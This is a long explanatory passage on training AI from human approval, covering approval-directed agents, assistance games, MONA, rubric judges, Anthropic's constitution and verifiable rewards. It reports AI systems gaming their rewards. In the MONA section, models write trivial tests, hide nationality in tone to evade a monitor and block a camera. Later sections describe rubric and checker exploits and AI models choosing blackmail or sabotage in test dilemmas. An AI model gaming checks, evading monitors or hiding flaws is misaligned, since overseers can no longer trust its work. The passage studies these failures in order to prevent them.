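Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since people who notice it will change the goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just acts carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice. Arthur also shuts down when told to, provided Hugh would approve, even if it calculates that staying on could be more useful.

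The overseer also needs to know less to judge an action than to judge a whole future, which might involve settling questions that humanity has never settled. To judge an action, the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence.

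However, Hugh's ratings must reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a rating of 1 to the best option and 0 to every other option, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

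### Treating behavior as a clue to a hidden goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a game between a person and a robot. The person knows θ, a set of numbers that describes what they want. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. In every round both receive the same reward,

R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

where s is the state of the world and a^H and a^R are the person's and the robot's actions. The robot does not take over the person's desires. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for them. Researchers now call such games assistance games. Everything the person does, including approving or objecting, can change the robot's beliefs about θ.

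Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator acts as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is often not the best thing for the person to do. In their example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each loses the person 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

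The robot therefore has to allow for the possibility that the person is teaching. In simulations of a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. They learned best when they assumed the teacher was moderately rational. A robot that assumed random behavior learned nothing, and one that assumed perfection couldn't tell many goals apart.

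Solving these games is hard even when the robot has a correct model of the person, because it must plan for how its own beliefs will change. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and relaxed the requirement that the person be rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes this planning as intractable while the robot is operating, and gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 percent of the best possible reward in the long run.

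### One flawed output in ten

Suppose that one in ten of a system's outputs has a serious flaw, and that raters approve 95 percent of sound outputs and 60 percent of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, they approve 855 sound ones and 60 flawed ones, so the chance that an approved output is flawed is 60/915, or 6.6 percent, down from 10 percent. If the flaws are hidden and raters approve 95 percent of both kinds, the chance stays at 95/950, or 10 percent.

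An agent trained to maximize these raters' approval can raise it from 91.5 to 95 percent either by no longer making flawed outputs or by hiding the flaws. Both raise approval equally, so the agent will tend to learn whichever is easier.

An assistance agent uses approval to decide what to do next. Suppose 10% of outputs are flawed, and a sound output is worth 1 to the user and a flawed one −10. Before any approval, the expected value of using an output is 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the agent should hold it back. Approval from raters who catch some flaws raises the expected value to 0.934 − 0.656, or about 0.28, so the agent should use the output. If the agent knows that raters can't see the flaws, approval doesn't change its estimate, and it should hold the output back or look for another test. The agent gains nothing by hiding flaws, because its reward depends on the output's actual value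 to the user.

This depends on the agent's model of the raters. If the agent assumes that they approve 60 percent of flawed outputs when they actually approve 95 percent, it will go ahead and lose 0.1 on average. More approvals make the mistake worse. After ten approvals that it treats as independent, the agent will put the chance of a flaw at 0.1 percent, when the actual chance is still 10 percent.

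Christiano's definition refers to approval upon reflection, which may differ from what raters say today. If Hugh knew everything the agent knew, he would presumably reject an output with a hidden flaw. A rater's verdict is therefore only evidence of what Hugh would say on reflection, and an approval-directed agent also needs to know how the two are related. The positions still differ on actions that are good for Hugh but that he would not recognize as good from the agent's evidence, however long he thought, because only an assistance agent should take them.

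### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used approval to stop agents from learning plans that their overseers don't understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to take a harmless-looking step that makes cheating possible later. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each action only on

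r_MONA(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where cheating took more than one step:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. With MONA it earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
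- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality always did. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never caught. For example, it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.
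- On a small grid, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. MONA's agent pushed in one.

The overseer's feedback was the same under both methods. MONA removed the agent's incentive to use one step to set up another, so the overseer did not have to detect the cheating.

The overseer has to judge whether a step seems useful. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to forecast how useful the step will be if the agent continues, because judging a plan is easier than making one. The forecast must not depend on actual results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a fixed model make the loan decision and using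 the outcome as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality, because the fixed model responded to the tone of the summaries.

Imperfect forecasts can still work, but an overseer that knows too little may teach the agent nothing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect forecasts in the box task with trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with perfect forecasts. The test provides little evidence about safety because training was very short and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

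MONA also can't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as sycophancy, because the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about that step. And the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't follow, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until after the game. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems, since developers can usually still detect when those systems cheat.

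### When the approver is wrong

If approval defines the target, the target includes every error the approver makes. Suppose Hugh would approve a transit plan, even after thinking about it, because he underestimates the cost of maintenance. The plan is then good by definition, and the agent has no reason to look for evidence against it.

Christiano's answer is to improve the approver, Hugh. AI assistants could help Hugh understand what the agent knows, and better overseers could supervise better agents, much as in iterated amplification. He also notes that giving an agent a goal raises the same problem, because people still have to say whose values count and what those people would want if they made no mistakes.

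This answer works better for ignorance than for bias because helpers who share Hugh's prejudice won't correct it, as with the copies in HCH. *Abstract approval-direction* also lists unsolved problems. Developers can't train on idealized reflection, so they have to use something like a week of discussion between a person and existing AI systems. An agent might also learn to choose actions that distort a person's judgment as soon as the person looks at them. Reflecting for much longer might change Hugh's priorities, so Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours.

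### A Minecraft assistant that has to guess the plan

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on very small problems, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct change to a block earns both of them 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

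The researchers first trained an assistant alongside a simulated person, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On average, the assistant built none of the house. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built 7 percent of the house.

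AssistanceZero separates predicting the blueprint from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero with a network that predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and a search uses these predictions to compare possible moves. This assistant built 27 percent of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

To plan this way, the assistant needs a realistic partner in training. The researchers built eight human models and compared them with records of five people building houses. Two learned to build well for reward, one of them close to Boltzmann rationality. Three copied the people's actions by behavioral cloning, and three combined cloning with planning, using a method called piKL. The table shows four of the eight. Prediction error is the cross entropy between the model's predictions and the actions of people building alone.

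| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Cloned from all the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloned, with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained for reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The clone predicted individual actions best, but it built too slowly because its small errors seem to have compounded. The researchers chose the clone with planning, which matched people reasonably well on both speed and prediction. The assistant trained with it also worked well with the other simulated people.

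With this partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to predict human building, much as a coding tool predicts a programmer's next line, built 2 percent. A version further trained to imitate an expert human assistant built 3 percent. The researchers did not run a full RLHF baseline, partly because raters would struggle to judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. The experiment therefore shows that the assistance game beat imitation on this task, but does not test whether it beats RLHF.

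Real people then tested the assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house alone and with three different assistants. On a five-point scale, participants rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

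Laidlaw and colleagues write that, "unlike RLHF, solving assistance games requires a human model" that can predict how a person will respond to the assistant's actions. The human models in RLHF only have to score answers, so developers can train a chatbot without predicting what the user will type next. In an assistance game, the assistant learns the goal from what the person does next, so a poor model of the person's behavior can lead it to infer the wrong goal.

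### Simulated users who are too helpful

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The judge would have access to the task, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested a closely related idea. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. The AI judges that set the reward could see the user's intent, but the assistant couldn't. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a language model told to play a user beat the untrained version only 51 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for one trained with a model fitted to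 real users' messages.

The role-playing model was too predictable. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. When AI models judged the results on a benchmark of real users' requests, using a larger role-playing model did not help, but using a larger version of the fitted model did. Realism mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no clear difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding the user.

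*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that exploited its simulated user. Developers rewarded the agent for drawing out information, and it learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. The overly cooperative user revealed another part of its hidden goal each time, so the researchers had to train with a stricter one. In a related simplification, the simulated users in the benchmarks listed in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) know the full task from the start, whereas real users often haven't worked out what they need.

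### When the model of the person is wrong

These failures illustrate the main objection to treating approval as evidence, that the inference is only as good as the model of the human. An approval-directed agent with a careless overseer does what the overseer approves, and the overseer can at least see this. An assistance agent with a wrong model can override what a person says because it has confidently and wrongly concluded that they want something else.

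Supporters can reply that the agent should be unsure about the person as well as the goal. In the example of the flawed outputs, suppose the agent considers it equally likely that its raters approve 60 percent of flawed outputs or 95 percent. Ten approvals then lower its estimate of the chance of a flaw only to about 5.3 percent, instead of 0.1 percent, because the approvals may carry no information. The agent could also check some outputs itself to learn which kind of raters it has.

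But the reply works only if something close to the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Adding possibilities makes the goal harder to identify, because behavior alone can't separate what people want from how they err. Developers have to limit the possibilities using other knowledge about people, such as Laidlaw's recordings of builders.

### Is there a hidden goal to find?

Assistance games assume that the person has a fixed goal, θ, from the start. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people often have no such goal. They form preferences as they go, from their values and reasons, and these preferences change as people learn, reflect or take up new ways of life. Some options may not be comparable at all. Suppose someone can't decide between a job abroad and staying near an aging parent. If the two were equal in value, a slightly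 higher salary would settle it, but often it doesn't, so a single number for each option can't represent the person's preferences.

Tan and colleagues take a third view, that raters who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are applying a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves. The raters' verdicts are then evidence of what the standard requires. Tan and colleagues conclude that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant would still learn what each user prefers, but it would leave hard choices to the user and might refuse to help someone harm others.

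They also warn against letting the goal change with each instruction while the system adds up its reward across all of them. Such a system could gain by talking users into requests that are easier to satisfy, for example by persuading someone who asked for a novel to accept a limerick. Reward functions seem acceptable to them for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

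This seems a better description of what raters do, but it doesn't make them more reliable. If raters approve 60 percent of flawed outputs while applying a standard of helpfulness, an approved output has the same 6.6 percent chance of being flawed. The proposal also adds a political question, because someone has to decide what the standard requires when people disagree.

### The removal test

Without an approver, approval-direction has no target, and the agent has no way to rank its actions. MONA would still have immediate rewards, which Farquhar and colleagues note are sometimes enough, but for most long tasks the agent would have no reason to take a useful first step. As in RLHF, an AI system or a hand-written rule can provide the approval instead of a person. Real outcomes can't replace approval in MONA, because using them brings back the cheating MONA was meant to prevent.

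An assistance game without its human model still determines what the robot should do. The robot learns nothing from the person, so it always acts on its initial beliefs. In the office supplies example, if the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, it makes 50 of each item, worth 50 on average. If the person teaches and the robot understands the lesson, its output is worth about 68. Without the human model, the game therefore no longer serves its purpose of helping a particular person, though the robot could still do things that nearly everyone wants, such as digging a foundation for a house.

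Developers can replace the formula for how people choose with a model learned from data, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, but they still need a way to calculate the reward in training. In Minecraft, a program did this by comparing the house with the blueprint. There is no blueprint for advice about a job abroad, and if an AI judge decides whether the advice met the user's goal, the judge's approval again defines the target.

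## Replacing human raters with AI judges, written principles or automatic checks

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and raters miss things, so developers often train with AI judges, written principles or programs that check answers instead. Even without human raters, RLHF can still involve a model of human judgment, because an AI judge or a set of tests can contain one.

### An AI in the rater's place

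Reinforcement learning from AI feedback keeps most of RLHF but has a language model compare the answers. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers using a principle from a short written list, and rewrote them. After training on the rewritten answers, the model produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. A reward model learned from these picks, as in RLHF. People still compared answers for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced human raters only on harmlessness.

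AI feedback replaces a model of particular raters with the general picture of human standards that the judge picked up in training. Suppose a principle tells the judge to prefer the less harmful answer, and a user has asked how to tell a young child that a grandparent has died. One answer is blunt and the other is evasive. The principle doesn't define harm, so the judge has to rely on what it has learned about children, grief and honesty from human writing and, if its developers used RLHF, from human ratings. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) likewise expect Claude models to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in their training.

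### Rubrics

A newer form of AI feedback gives the judge a rubric, a checklist for one particular question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Constitutional AI, which applied the same principles to every question. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and

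reward = ( weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided ) / total weight

where all weights count as positive numbers. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about medication and −2 for naming a dose. An answer that advises urgent care, forgets medication and names no dose earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. AI systems derive other rubrics from a reference answer. In both cases, the rubric reflects someone's idea of a good answer, and the score depends on how the judge interprets the rubric.

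Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge scoring its answers against rubrics. Three frontier models from different developers graded the same answers. With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the scores from the three frontier models leveled off. On medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that all three models rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Many of the judges' mistakes were simple, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

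A better judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the three frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's 86 percent of the time when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's 78 percent of the time when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only about 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content, probably because it is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem.

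*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the general problem as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training responds only to differences between scores, so a judge that gave every answer an extra point would do no harm. Biases that depend on the answer, such as favoring length or flattery, are harmful because a model can raise its score by exploiting them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this exploitation by also grading answers with a stronger judge during training and watching for a growing gap between the two judges' scores. This check can't detect a bias that both judges share.

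### AI judges make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges err on the same comparisons. Ten judges built from five open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, by the formula used for correlated votes in a tree of Hughs. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

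These models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err on 8 percent of comparisons and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64 percent. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5 percent, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, a majority vote of the three models was right 68 percent of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71 percent.

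Choosing models from different developers did not help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same developer. The cause is unclear, but Hossain and colleagues mention shared training text, similar later training and similar prompts as possibilities. When they trained three small models as judges with reinforcement learning, the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so that kind of training is probably not the whole explanation.

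Human panels also share errors, but apparently fewer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. Nine models from seven families were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while a rough estimate for panels of ten people was 4.0 to 5.8. On one dataset, the nine models were wrong 9 percent of the time when they all agreed. Letting AI judges debate doesn't necessarily help. *SLMJury* found that it lowered the accuracy of small AI judges.

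These studies often count a judgment as wrong when it differs from what most people said. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven sets of ratings that used a graded scale. On six of the seven, most of the AI judges gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the rubrics didn't state. A panel of AI judges can therefore agree with one another while applying a different standard from the people they replace.

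### Who interprets a constitution?

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The current one, from January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, because Anthropic thinks a model needs those reasons to apply the principles to new situations. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for later models, including conversations where the document is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Several Claude models are also listed among its authors.

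Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such data in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of examples and counted how often it took the unethical option.

| Added training data | Unethical choices in the test |
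|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasoned about its values | about 3% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own, rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

Demonstrations of good behavior helped only a little, and explaining the reasons for it helped much more. Training on the advice data also worked with a small fraction of the text needed when training on similar dilemmas, even though the test put the AI itself in the dilemma.

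In the crucial final step, Claude Sonnet 4 read each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and revised the response, so the revisions depended on its interpretation of the constitution. The same model had made unethical choices in 22 percent of the tests, but the researchers used it because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to making them. The method seems to work because the model can recognize good conduct in a document it is editing even when it doesn't always behave that way itself. But if it misreads a passage in the same way each time, the misreading goes into the training data.

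A reward model built for RLHF did worse than an AI judge at selecting good examples from the similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model, much like Claude at the time, had a poor representation of appropriate behavior in these situations. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating, and they say developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

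### Rewards from programs

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives the reward without predicting a rater's judgment. It might compare a final answer with a known one, run tests on code or check a formal proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage over RLHF. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) points out that the method works only where reliable checks and good reference answers exist.

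Models can also exploit incomplete checks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly. Models trained with RLVR, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name, and some disguised the list as a rule. Models trained without RLVR never did this. Across all models, these shortcuts appeared 40 times on the ten easier levels of the task and 458 times on the ten harder ones.

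The researchers then trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. The copy trained with the simple checker increasingly learned the shortcut. The stricter checker also applied each rule to the same trains under new names, so a rule that only listed names would fail, and the copy trained with it did not learn the shortcut.

The formula for RLHF's best attainable policy suggests why shortcuts are more common on hard problems. If the checker's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, replaces the reward model's score, the formula multiplies the original probability of every passing answer by the same factor, exp(1/λ), before normalizing. This factor is about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. If the original model finds a proper solution to a hard problem 0.05 percent of the time and a shortcut that passes the check 0.1 percent of the time, then after full optimization about 32 percent of its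 answers are proper solutions and 65 percent are shortcuts. On an easy problem that the original model already solves 30 percent of the time, the same shortcut makes up only about 0.3 percent of answers after optimization.

The formula also shows that the original model still matters. The checker scores all passing answers equally, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities, which human writing has shaped. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude falls back on expectations from its original training text, including science fiction about AI, in situations that its safety training didn't cover. Training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent.

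Checkers can also misjudge the reasons given for an answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked an action. A program could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation. They then trained the model with flawed checkers, one of which tested only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to add unnecessary facts, in one case listing eight when only three mattered. This checker's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact check raised quality to 0.87. The harm varied in size across ten replications but occurred in all of them.

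*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of training does not help detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. Its proposed correction requires audits that label some answers as right or wrong.

Whether a method counts as cheating can also be a matter of judgment. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that 8 to 44 percent of frontier models' correct answers to hard science problems came from shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or searching numerically. One model, asked to find six consecutive primes with a given product, tried numbers near the product's sixth root until one set worked. That is a failure if the problem is meant to train number theory, but not if someone just needs the primes.

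### One coding request, three scorers

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues in open-source software. The request was to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, escapes special characters (replaces them with codes that browsers can safely display). Another Django function, which turns web addresses into links, depends on those codes. A fix that changes the escaping but not the link function is incomplete, but it passes the developers' tests because none of them runs the link function.

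| Scorer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater reading the code | Confusing code; a fix that isn't what the user meant | Whether the code runs; the forgotten link function, unless the rater knows to look for it |
| AI judge with a rubric | Anything on the checklist, for every answer in training | Faults that the checklist leaves out; criteria that are only partly met; whether the code runs |
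| Automatic tests | Wrong output on the tested inputs, however good the code looks | Anything that the tests don't run; unreadable code; a misunderstood request |

A rater or an AI judge could catch the forgotten function if someone mentioned it, and one more test would catch it every time, but a person or a model first has to think of the function.

More tests help, but they also reflect their writers' assumptions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to the benchmark. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed the old tests. But *SWE-ABS* first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 issues, because those tests depended on details of the reference solution and could have rejected a different but correct fix.

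Formal proofs can cover every input that a specification describes. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues and found flaws in about a quarter of the fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed every test. Given a correct specification, the model resolved 95 percent of the issues, up from 85 percent. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of what the issue required. Ma and colleagues note that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches a request in ordinary language. People who use a proof checker therefore have to judge the specification instead of the code.

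### The removal test

RLHF needs raters or a substitute for them to provide its training signal. All the substitutes in this section provide a signal and a definite answer, but only some serve RLHF's purpose of training systems on tasks where nobody can write down the reward.

RLHF with an AI judge still works on tasks such as giving advice and writing condolence letters, whether or not the judge has a rubric or a constitution. The judge still needs a model of human judgment to apply words like "harmful" or "kind". That model is emergent inside the judge, and using several judges doesn't remove its errors if they all learned the same ones.

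An automatic check can score arithmetic or a sorted list without a model of a rater, which is an improvement, but it can't replace a rater for a condolence letter. People still choose the tasks, decide what a correct answer is and write the pretraining text. A trained system may still learn what its grader rewards, as o3 did.

Developers sometimes bring back a model of human judgment even when an automatic check exists. Suppose a user asks for a poem that mentions a river three times, and the model writes about a train and adds "river, river, river" at the end. A program that counts words would accept this. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes two earlier remedies for this kind of cheating, which add either a reward model trained on preferences or an AI judge that checks whether the reply does what the user intended.
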